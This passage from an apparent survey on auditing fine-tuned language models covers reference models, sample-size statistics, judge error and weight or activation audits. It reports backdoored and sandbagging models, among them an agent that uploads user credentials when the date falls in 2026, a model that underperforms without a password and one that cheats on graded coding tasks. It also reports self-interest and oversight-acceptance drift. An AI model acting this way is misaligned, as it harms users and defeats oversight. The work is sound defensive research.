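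There are at least three possible explanations. The poisoning may have weakened refusal even without the string, which would be drift. The scores may instead come from the backdoor, since a harmful request without the string resembles the trigger, just as an ordinary question about Harry Potter does. Or the two models may have learned to refuse in different ways. The clean model was the public Llama-2 chat model, which shares a base model with the suspect models but is not their ancestor. The researchers consider the effect too concentrated on harmful requests to be an ordinary difference between models, but they have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering. Measuring how often the poisoned models refused harmful requests without the string would help test the first explanation.

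Other results suggest that a change confined to one category of prompts can remain detectable after the matching step. One suspect model was a version of Gemma 2 trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The group of multiple-choice questions without the password had a z-score of 12.7. The poor performance affected a whole category of prompts, as drift might, although the training had also deliberately tied it to the absence of the password.

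Another suspect model, a version of OLMo 3, had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Prompts that explained how an automatic system would grade the answer scored 8.9. But this model's further training was almost entirely on such tasks, so the score may reflect the training as a whole rather than the cheating. Haselhorst and colleagues expect that, after broader training, all prompts of this type would shift together and the method would pick out only those with some additional anomaly. The method would presumably also miss drift that affected all harmful requests about equally if the tester compared those requests only with one another.

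Nobody appears to have tested activation-matched fine-tuning on a model known to have drifted without a trigger. The closest case is the control without a backdoor, which the researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened Llama-2's safety in the experiment by Qi and colleagues (2023). If it also weakened the control's safety, the method missed the change. But the researchers did not report how often the control refused harmful requests, so it may not have drifted.

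A proper test would start with a fine-tuned model whose compliance rate had clearly risen on every category of harmful request, and a matched benign fine-tune whose rate had not. The tester would apply the method to both and compare the z-scores of the harmful groups. They could also measure the clean model's compliance rate before and after matching. A rise would suggest that it had learned the drift from benign prompts alone, which would explain a low mismatch. The comparison would be uninformative if the supposedly clean model already had the same fault.

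For drift, it may be better to compare the suspect model with the original before any matching, while all of v(x) is still present.

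## Which reference to compare a fine-tuned model with

The most obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is its original checkpoint, the copy saved before fine-tuning. A tester can also use a matched benign fine-tune, a population of benign fine-tunes or a fixed standard. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to know, and the same model can look badly changed against one reference and ordinary against another.

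| Reference | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | Did anything change? | The original model, or a record of its answers |
| Matched benign fine-tune | Did the harmful content change it? | The original, the training recipe and comparable harmless data |
| Population of benign fine-tunes | Is this change unusual? | Several ordinary fine-tunes of the same original |
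| Fixed standard | Is the model acceptable now, whatever it was before? | A set of test requests and a required score |

### Splitting a fall in refusals

Kaplan's refusal rates for Qwen3.5-9B show how much the choice matters. They were 87.1% for the original model (O), 78.6% after training on correct medical advice (M) and 62.3% after training on harmful advice (S). The total fall has two parts:

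O − S = (O − M) + (M − S)

24.8 = 8.5 + 16.3 points.

The model trained on correct advice is a matched benign fine-tune, because the two training runs differed only in the answers. The 16.3 points therefore estimate the effect of the harmful content, and the 8.5 points estimate the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The phrase "fine-tuning as such" needs some care, because all fine-tuning data has content. Correct answers about law or cooking might have lowered refusals by more or less than correct medical answers did. That would change how much of the drop is attributed to fine-tuning as such, but the total drop would stay the same.

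The split is also imprecise, because the test has only 35 questions. For a similar comparison, Kaplan gives a minimum detectable drift of 14.7 points, meaning the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time. That is 2.8 standard errors, so one standard error is about 5 points and a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. On that basis, the effect of fine-tuning as such could be anywhere from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 19, which includes zero. The effect of the harmful content could be a fall of 6 to 27 points. The two errors are linked because both parts are calculated from M, with opposite signs. If M were really 5 points lower, fine-tuning as such would account for 5 more points of the fall and the harmful content for 5 fewer.

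In other conditions, benign training had a much larger effect. After training on correct advice alone, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's, and the rate for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched off was 31 points lower. A tester who compared such a model only with another correct-advice fine-tune would find no drift, because both would show the same drop. But a user who asks for help with a crime gets the same answer whether harmful or harmless training data weakened the refusal. The matched reference helps to identify the cause of a change, but the original model is better for measuring its full size.

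Researchers don't all use the same reference. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measures drift as the fall in average refusal rate from the original safety-trained model. Kaplan's main comparisons use the matched benign fine-tune. For the same model, the first method would give 24.8 points of drift and the second 16.3, so a reader has to check the reference before comparing results from different papers.

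A matched benign fine-tune also needs suitable harmless data, which may not exist. For a second experiment, on financial advice, only the risky answers were public, so Kaplan had another open model write prudent answers to the same questions, matched in length and tone. The two sets of answers may still differ in style, and the effects of that difference would be mistaken for effects of the risky advice.

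### An audit of the weights against a matched model

Pallakonda and colleagues used a matched benign fine-tune to audit the weights of SilentCall, their backdoored software agent. From each weight matrix they examined, they drew a random sample of 100,000 weights and compared its distribution with the original model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They summarised each model by its largest statistic across the matrices.

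| Model | Benign fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.5 |

At both 4B and 8B, the poisoned model had moved further from the original than the benign one had. But the benign 8B model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single distance threshold would work for both sizes. To interpret the distance, a tester needs to know how far harmless training with the same recipe moves the same model.

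Part of the difference came from longer training. The poisoned dataset was twice as large, so the poisoned models had trained for about 400 steps and the benign ones for 200. When the researchers compared the models after about 200 steps each, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. They had suggested treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, and the larger model's ratio was now below that threshold.

The audit requires the suspect's training recipe, which a publisher can misreport, and nobody has tested how large an error the audit tolerates. It also uses only one benign training run per model size, so it can't show how much benign runs differ from one another.

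The audit worked on a backdoor but may not work on drift. The statistic measures how far the weights moved, not whether the movement made the model more compliant. Kaplan's correct and harmful training sets were the same size and covered the same questions, so the two fine-tunes might move the weights about equally far and still differ by 16 points in refusals.

### What counts as unusual

Measuring how much benign fine-tunes vary requires several of them, not just one. Suppose that benign fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal rate by 9 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If a suspect model's rate fell by 25 points, that is (25 − 9)/5 = 3.2 standard deviations above the average fall, which is hard to attribute to ordinary training. A fall of 12 points would be unremarkable, because it is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average.

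The comparison needs a fairly large population of benign fine-tunes to be convincing. If the suspect is just another benign fine-tune, the chance that it shows the largest fall among itself and n others is 1/(n + 1). That is 17% with five others, 5% with 19, and 1% with 99. A tester can use fewer models by assuming that the falls follow a normal distribution, but five are too few to check that assumption.

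Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with a population of clean fine-tunes. To find the trigger, it scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's processing of that token. The raw scores mostly reflect the original model, and the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method removes this shared part by expressing each score as the number of standard deviations above the average for the clean fine-tunes. In three models where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised scores identified part of the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

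The clean fine-tunes did not have to share the suspect model's task, but their training settings mattered. Two of the six clean models in that test raised false alarms. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. After each model's weight changes were rescaled to a typical size, the detector raised no false alarms and caught every backdoored model.

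Other detectors learn from populations of clean and poisoned models. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on 400 benign and 100 poisoned LoRA adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The classifier uses 20 numbers that describe the adapter's changes to four weight matrices in one layer, including how large the changes are and how concentrated they are in a single direction. It correctly classified all 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters for each model.

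There were no false alarms among 50 benign adapters, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, a hub that screened 100,000 benign adapters would wrongly flag about 6,000. Each model family also needed its own classifier, because adapters for different families differ more from one another than poisoned adapters differ from benign ones. The most informative statistic also varied between families.

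Backdoors appear to be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Lelle used a simpler statistic, the variation in the size of an adapter's changes across the parts of the model. It perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. For the 7B version this fell to 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. At that size, the random seed of the training run affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The 0.65 figure is imprecise because there were only four clean 7B adapters, but it is consistent with the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. Khilar quotes that report as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

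Thresholds also don't transfer between LoRA adapters of different ranks. The rank limits how complex an adapter's changes can be. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This problem is solvable because a tester can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but each rank requires training a new set of reference adapters.

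These classifiers were trained to recognise backdoors, and some of the adapters labelled benign in their training data may have drifted. A quarter of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' benign training adapters were trained on Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuning on these datasets weakened Llama-2's refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues (2023). Nobody reports whether these adapters weakened refusals too. If they did, the classifier learned to pass adapters that weaken refusals. Training a classifier to detect drift would require labelling each adapter by its measured change in compliance with harmful requests, not by whether its training data contained a trigger.

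Even a perfectly clean population shows a tester only what is normal. If ordinary fine-tuning lowers refusals by 31 points, as it did for Qwen with reasoning off, a suspect model with the same fall will look typical despite that loss.

### A standard that does not depend on another model

A fixed standard avoids this problem by setting a required score in advance. If a company required a refusal rate of at least 75% on Kaplan's requests, the original model and the correct-advice model would pass and the harmful-advice model would fail. At 85%, only the original would pass. At 90%, all three would fail, even the unaltered original.

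A model can therefore pass after drifting a long way, or fail without drifting at all. This is right for a deployment decision, where the model's history doesn't matter, but it is of little use to someone investigating what a fine-tune did.

The standard also has to allow for chance. The correct-advice model's 78.6% is above the 75% requirement, but with only 35 questions, its true rate could easily be 10 points lower. A cautious company would want the whole confidence interval to be above 75%, which would take many more questions.

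A high refusal rate is also not enough, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Seth and colleagues average the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests and separately report how often the model refuses 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming. They advise against certifying a model on the average alone. A 35-point fall on one set would lower the average by only 5 points.

### Missing references and references from another family

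A tester may not have the original model. The provider may have withdrawn it, or the publisher of the fine-tuned model may not say which model it came from. Without it, the tester can still test the fine-tuned model against a fixed standard, but can't work out how much of the result is due to fine-tuning.

Losing only the matched benign fine-tune is less serious. In an early version of the method, Khilar tried references of decreasing quality on three backdoored models and recorded where one word of the trigger ranked among 49,152 tokens. The best reference was a model trained with the same random seed and the same trigger phrases, but with honest answers.

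| Reference | Rank of the trigger word in the three models |
|---|---|
| Twin with honest answers | 1, 1, 1 |
| Ordinary clean fine-tune | 1, 2, 1 |
| Original model only | 1, 3, 5 |

Only the scores for the twin were standardised, so the closeness of the reference may not explain the whole difference. Using the original alone as the reference still put the word near the top.

A model from another family is a much worse substitute. Its weight matrices usually have different shapes, so a tester can't subtract one set of weights from the other. Activations are also harder to compare. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a reference from a different family in their activation-matching method, triggered prompts scored about 3 or 4 standard deviations above normal, down from about 7 to 10. These scores still exposed the trigger, but fainter signals from related prompts could be lost in the noise.

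Comparing answers across model families is easy, but differences between the families can obscure the drift. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to models from four companies. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that produced harmful content, was 9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 62% for Mistral's Pixtral 12B. That 53-point gap is unrelated to drift and much larger than a change of 10 or 20 points that drift might cause.

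### References that have drifted too

A reference that is available and closely related to the suspect can still have the same fault. If fine-tuning lowered the suspect's refusal rate by d points, and the reference's rate had already fallen by c points from the same starting level, the measured fall is only d − c points.

| True fall in the suspect, d | Fall in the reference, c | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
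| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | −20 |

In the third row, the shared fault cancels completely. In the last row, the suspect model is unchanged but seems to have become 20 points safer.

This can happen without bad intent. A company that builds a new assistant from last year's fine-tuned model might treat that model as the original, even though it had already drifted. A tester might collect a reference population from a public hub, as Yoshida and colleagues did with their 213 fine-tunes, without knowing which models were trained on harmful data.

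Haselhorst and colleagues found an unusually large difference between how the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5 processed questions on topics sensitive in China. If both the suspect model and the reference had learned the same censorship of these topics, a comparison could miss it. If only the reference had learned it, the comparison would flag the uncensored suspect, because a difference in activations doesn't show which model is abnormal.

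Using several references helps with only one of these errors. A tester who raises an alarm only when the suspect differs from most of the references will ignore a quirk of any single one. But if most of them share the suspect's fault, the tester will miss it, because only the few references without the fault disagree with the suspect. Raising an alarm at any disagreement would catch the fault but also flag every quirk. If all the references inherited the fault from a common ancestor, neither rule works, and the tester needs an earlier model without the fault or a fixed standard.

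### References replaced at every release

A provider that tests each new release against the previous one has a rolling reference. This is a reasonable way to find out what the latest update did, but it can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model starts with a refusal rate of 95% and loses 5 points at each of four releases. The table assumes a test with a minimum detectable drift of 14.7 points, as in Kaplan's comparison, and the same precision at every release.

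| Release | Refusal rate | Fall since the previous release | Chance of detecting it | Fall since the original | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 16% | 5 | 16% |
| 2 | 85% | 5 | 16% | 10 | 48% |
| 3 | 80% | 5 | 16% | 15 | 82% |
| 4 | 75% | 5 | 16% | 20 | 97% |

Each release declines from the previous one by well under the detection limit, but after four releases the total decline is above it. By then, a tester who kept the original model as the reference would almost certainly find the decline.

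About half the time, at least one of the four tests in the rolling comparison would raise an alarm by chance. But an observed fall has to exceed about 10 points to count as significant, so the fall that raised the alarm would be at least twice that release's true fall and still leave out half of the total. The provider might reasonably treat it as a problem with a single update, fix that update and carry on.

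Formally certifying that each release is equivalent to the previous one doesn't stop drift from accumulating. If every release is within m points of the one before, n releases can still drift by up to n × m points. With the 5-point margin that Elcock and colleagues used, the fourth release after the original could be 20 points below it.

The remedy is to keep the original reference as well as the latest one. A provider can store the original model. A customer with only API access can store the model's answers to a fixed set of requests, as Kaplan recommends, and score the old and new answers with the same judge. This works only for requests the customer included before the model changed.

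Ford and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. They sent their 726 prompts to four models that accept text and images, and later to a successor of each. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half expressed the same requests with an image. Human raters judged how harmful the answers were.

| Earlier release → later release | Attack success, earlier | Attack success, later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
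| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 |

Some changes were larger than the totals show. For the GPT models, attack success rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% on text. A company that used GPT only for text would have seen a small improvement. The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer outright refusals, which probably explains part of why attacks on them succeeded more often.

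The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The first round had 17 raters and the second had 12, and a stricter or more lenient group could have moved all the later figures in the same direction. That alone could not explain why two families got worse and two got better. The paper also gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 elsewhere, which would make the increases for those two families larger.

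The study also can't identify a cause, because the later models are not simply fine-tunes of the earlier ones. The companies may have changed the architecture, the training data, the safety training or the filters around the model. The earlier release serves as the original checkpoint, one of the four references, so the comparison shows only that something changed. To attribute a rise to harmful content, an outside tester would need a matched model, which only the company could train.

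The interval between tests also affects whether drift is detected. With 726 prompts, the Claude comparison can detect a drift of about 5 points at best, assuming the prompts are independent and the raters agree. The 10-point rise is well above that. If it had come in three equal steps, with a test after each, each step would have been about 3 points and probably missed.

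## Measuring the shift in a model's answers

A single refusal rate cannot show drift, so a tester has to compare the suspect model's rate with a reference model's. Chance can also produce a difference, since two batches of answers from the same unchanged model rarely give exactly the same rate. The tester needs to know how large a difference chance could produce, which depends mostly on the number of prompts.

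### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a tester sends n harmful requests to each model, drawing a separate random selection for each, and the true refusal rates are p₁ and p₂. The difference between the measured rates has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

A test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real difference to pass that mark 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

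n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. A fall from 90% to 85% therefore needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per model.

| Refusal rate, reference → suspect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 95% → 75% | About 46 |
| 90% → 85% | About 680 |
| 50% → 45% | About 1,560 |
| 99.6% → 99.1% | About 4,050 |

The last row matters because many studies report rates of misaligned answers below 1%. Kaplan does the same calculation for a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% and also gets about 4,000 replies from each model. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, automates such calculations.

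### Asking both models the same questions

The formula assumes that each model gets its own sample of requests, so one sample may be harder than the other by chance. Giving both models the same requests removes that source of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance of the difference then falls by twice the covariance of the two models' scores. The more the models agree about which requests to refuse, the fewer requests the tester needs.

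Let f be the share of requests that only the reference refuses and g the share that only the suspect refuses. The fall in the refusal rate is f − g, and the variance per request is f + g − (f − g)². The table applies these formulas to the fall from 90% to 85%.

| Only the reference refuses | Only the suspect refuses | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 8.5% | About 680 |
| 10% | 5% | About 460 |
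| 7% | 2% | About 270 |
| 5% | 0% | About 150 |

The top row describes two models whose refusals are unrelated, so asking both the same questions doesn't help. In the bottom row, the suspect model has stopped refusing 5% of the requests and treats the rest the same way the reference model does.

A fine-tuned model and its original should usually be closer to the bottom row than the top. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired comparison in general because it gives more precision from the same data. It requires the reference's answer to each request, so a customer who stored only last year's overall refusal rate can't use it.

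Sampling several answers to each request also reduces noise. In Miller's example, where the probability of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most likely word. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal from 95% to 60%. At temperature zero, the model would refuse both before and after fine-tuning, so its answers would not show the 35-point drop.

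### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan built a test of three tendencies around these statistics and checked how well it measures them. The self-interest questions test whether a model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require, and the oversight questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 question families, and each family asks one question in six wordings. The third set is the 35 harmful requests described earlier.

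Answers to six wordings of one question are correlated, so they provide less evidence than answers to six independent questions. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be for independent questions. Kaplan therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole families of wordings.

The first check is a null test, in which every model answers every question twice and Kaplan compares the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Over 40 comparisons on self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance.

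Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of harmful answers (the dose) from 0% to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful content differed. The main reference is the 0% model, a matched benign fine-tune.

For self-interest, the minimum detectable drift (2.8 standard errors) was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning on, about 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama 3.1 8B. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and rates so close to 100% vary less. For the harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

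When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed, using the end of the 90% confidence interval that is further from zero. With reasoning on, the interval for the 75% dose was −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a fall of more than 3 points is unlikely. With reasoning off, the interval for the 25% dose was −9.2 to +0.3 points, so a 9-point fall is still plausible. The 3-point bound is somewhat optimistic because it ignores differences of up to about 3 points that Kaplan found between runs of the unmodified model on different servers.

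### Drift that reasoning hides

The table shows how much the share of aligned self-interest answers changed relative to the 0% model, in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off |
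|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not trained | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

At the 75% dose, a tester who left reasoning on would conclude that the model had hardly changed. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a fall of 30.4 points. Kaplan's readings of the model's activations also changed steadily with the dose, which supports the view that the model had learned the change and that reasoning kept it out of the answers.

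In a separate run at the 75% dose, only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before the model finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is less certain.

Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies, so the model does not appear to have been reaching selfish conclusions in its reasoning and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. These results come from one fairly small reasoning model, and the range of doses that reasoning can hide may be quite different in larger ones.

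The gap between a model's answers with reasoning on and off must be compared with a reference, like other within-model contrasts, because untouched models have a gap too. The figures below for the 25% and 75% doses combine the 0% model's rates with the drifts in the previous table.

| Qwen model | Aligned, reasoning on | Aligned, reasoning off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.6% | 82.8% | 12.8 points |
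| 0% harmful | 96.6% | 87.8% | 8.8 points |
| 25% harmful | 96.6% | 83.1% | 13.5 points |
| 75% harmful | 95.4% | 57.4% | 38.0 points |
| 100% harmful | 84.5% | 44.8% | 39.7 points |

The model trained on 25% harmful data has almost the same gap as the unmodified one. The gaps at 75% and 100% are also nearly equal, although the drift with reasoning off is 12 points larger at 100%. A tester would find a gap of 38 points suspicious only if they knew that this model's gap is normally around 10. Even then, any drift common to both settings cancels out, so the tester has to compare the suspect model with the reference separately in each setting.

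### Noise from answers and training runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's compliance changes when it gets the same request again. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, five times at each. A judge classified each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

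Many of these changes cancel out in an overall refusal rate, but they make any single answer weak evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, one answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. By Larsen's criterion, about 89% of requests for copyrighted material got inconsistent verdicts, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm, so a test with many copyright requests will be noisier than one without them.

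Fine-tuning adds another source of noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each training run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. When they tested the same model five times, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Even so, every open model they fine-tuned on the two public datasets became substantially more compliant than it was before.

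A tester who only wants to know whether a particular suspect model complies more than its original can treat both models as fixed and use more prompts to get a more precise answer. Testing whether the harmful data caused the difference between a suspect and its matched benign fine-tune also requires accounting for variation between seeds, because each training run could have turned out differently by chance.

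Suppose models trained on the same data have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points, before any noise from the prompts. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable drift of about 12 points, and adding prompts cannot lower it. Averaging five training runs on each side would reduce it to about 5 points. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed fairly well, with drifts of 12.1 and 12.4 points for Qwen at the 100% dose with reasoning on, and 30.6 and 25.3 for Llama.

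### What an overall average hides

A precise overall score can still miss drift in one tendency. In Kaplan's preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

Suppose a test divides its prompts equally among k dimensions and the model's answers have shifted in only one. The shift in that dimension is k times the shift in the average across all k, while its standard error is only about √k times as large. Testing the dimension separately is therefore about √k times as sensitive, or about 2.6 times with seven dimensions.

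Testing many dimensions separately also makes a false alarm more likely. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 54%. Kaplan dealt with this by writing new questions for the two dimensions that had moved most. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18, which was still a clear drop, but the oversight result with reasoning on did not replicate well.

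Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can also disagree. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical data, and the model then refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the direction of the change can depend on the benchmark. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on school mathematics gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of requests and more on another.

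General benchmarks may also leave out the risks that matter most for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. All the rates on the fair-lending prompts are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts. If so, the rise is from 16 answers to 23, which suggests an effect but gives an imprecise estimate of its size. The original model often gave such justifications too, so a tester who saw only the 95.8% would overestimate the effect of fine-tuning.

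In other cases, the quality people normally measure improves while another gets worse. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to decide whether answering a question correctly requires recognising real differences between demographic groups. Accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but some explanations became more harmful. In their example, the original model wrongly says that a Catholic diocese should ignore religion when hiring a director of religious education. The fine-tuned model correctly says that religion is relevant, but adds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues found such cases by comparing the two models' explanations of the same question, which accuracy doesn't measure.

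### When a judge's errors cancel

Most of these results depend on a second model that judges the answers. Kaplan argues that the judge can be imperfect, because errors it makes equally with both models being compared cancel out. This is largely right, but the errors can still affect the size of the measured drift.

Suppose the judge recognises a share a of harmful answers and mistakes a share b of safe answers for harmful ones. If a model's true compliance rate is C, the measured rate is

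b + (a − b) × C.

For a suspect with compliance rate S and a reference with rate R, the measured difference is (a − b) × (S − R). Subtraction cancels the constant b, but the factor a − b remains and makes the drift look smaller than it is. Kaplan's judge of medical advice labelled 77% of known harmful answers as harmful (a = 0.77) and none of the correct ones (b = 0), so a − b was 0.77. If the same rates applied to the fine-tuned models, the harmful-answer rate of 54% measured at the 100% dose would correspond to a true rate of about 70%.

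The comparison fails if a model starts giving a kind of harmful answer that the judge never recognises. For that kind, a is zero, so the model's score could stay the same. A judge that checked only the yes-or-no decisions in Pan and colleagues' experiment would miss the harmful explanations.

A judge's errors can also differ between the two models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and some then responded to harmful requests with a single letter too. The judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%, and Qwen3-8B's from 7% to 36%. Much of that rise probably comes from these labelling errors.

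A null test would not reveal this error, because both samples from the fine-tuned model would contain the same kind of reply. Reading some of the replies would reveal it quickly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring how improbable the replies are under another language model, which gives a rough automatic check for incoherent text.

### Why averages miss a backdoor

Comparing average answers between models can find broad drift but easily misses a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues' benchmark tests missed the one in SilentCall, the agent that uploads credentials when the date is in 2026. The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter version.

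| Benchmark | Original model | Benign fine-tune | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 67.0% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.2% | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 78.3% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 42.2% | 35.4% | 33.0% |

The benign and backdoored models both scored more than 11 points below the original on truthfulness, so the benchmark showed a general effect of the training but not the backdoor. The 7.7-point gap between the two models on BBQ is not good evidence of poisoning, because benign training alone lowered the smaller model's BBQ score by 11 points. The smaller model's backdoored and benign versions scored within 3.5 points of each other on all four benchmarks.

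If a share t of the test prompts contains the trigger, and the trigger raises the rate of the unwanted behaviour by e, the average rate across all prompts rises by only t × e. Suppose a trigger removes every refusal but appears in 1% of the prompts. A refusal rate of 90% then falls to 89.1%. By the formula for independent samples, a tester would need about 18,000 prompts per model to detect that change. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger in even 1% of their prompts. These four benchmarks also don't count uploads, so SilentCall could send the user's credentials during the test without lowering its score.

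Pallakonda and colleagues had more success when they counted uploads directly. They sent the models requests with dates before 2026 and raised the temperature to 2.0, which made the choice of each token much more random. The backdoored models attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of cases, while the benign fine-tunes never did in 12,000 trials across the temperatures tested. The average over untriggered prompts exposed this backdoor, but only because the researchers already knew which command to look for.

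## Measuring the shift in weights and activations

A tester who has the weights of both models can compare their internals without generating or judging any answers. This takes less work, and it might reveal drift that doesn't show in the answers. Qwen's answers, for example, did not show its drift when Kaplan left its reasoning on. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's internals, as the audit of SilentCall's weights showed, so the size of the change is not enough to identify drift. Some methods instead measure movement along directions that represent particular traits, such as harmlessness. Others find the largest change and describe it in words.

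### How trait-space monitoring works

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) track a model's activations during fine-tuning. They wanted a low-compute way to notice emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow fault to unrelated conversations.

1. Choose seven traits. The researchers used honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility, which means accepting correction.
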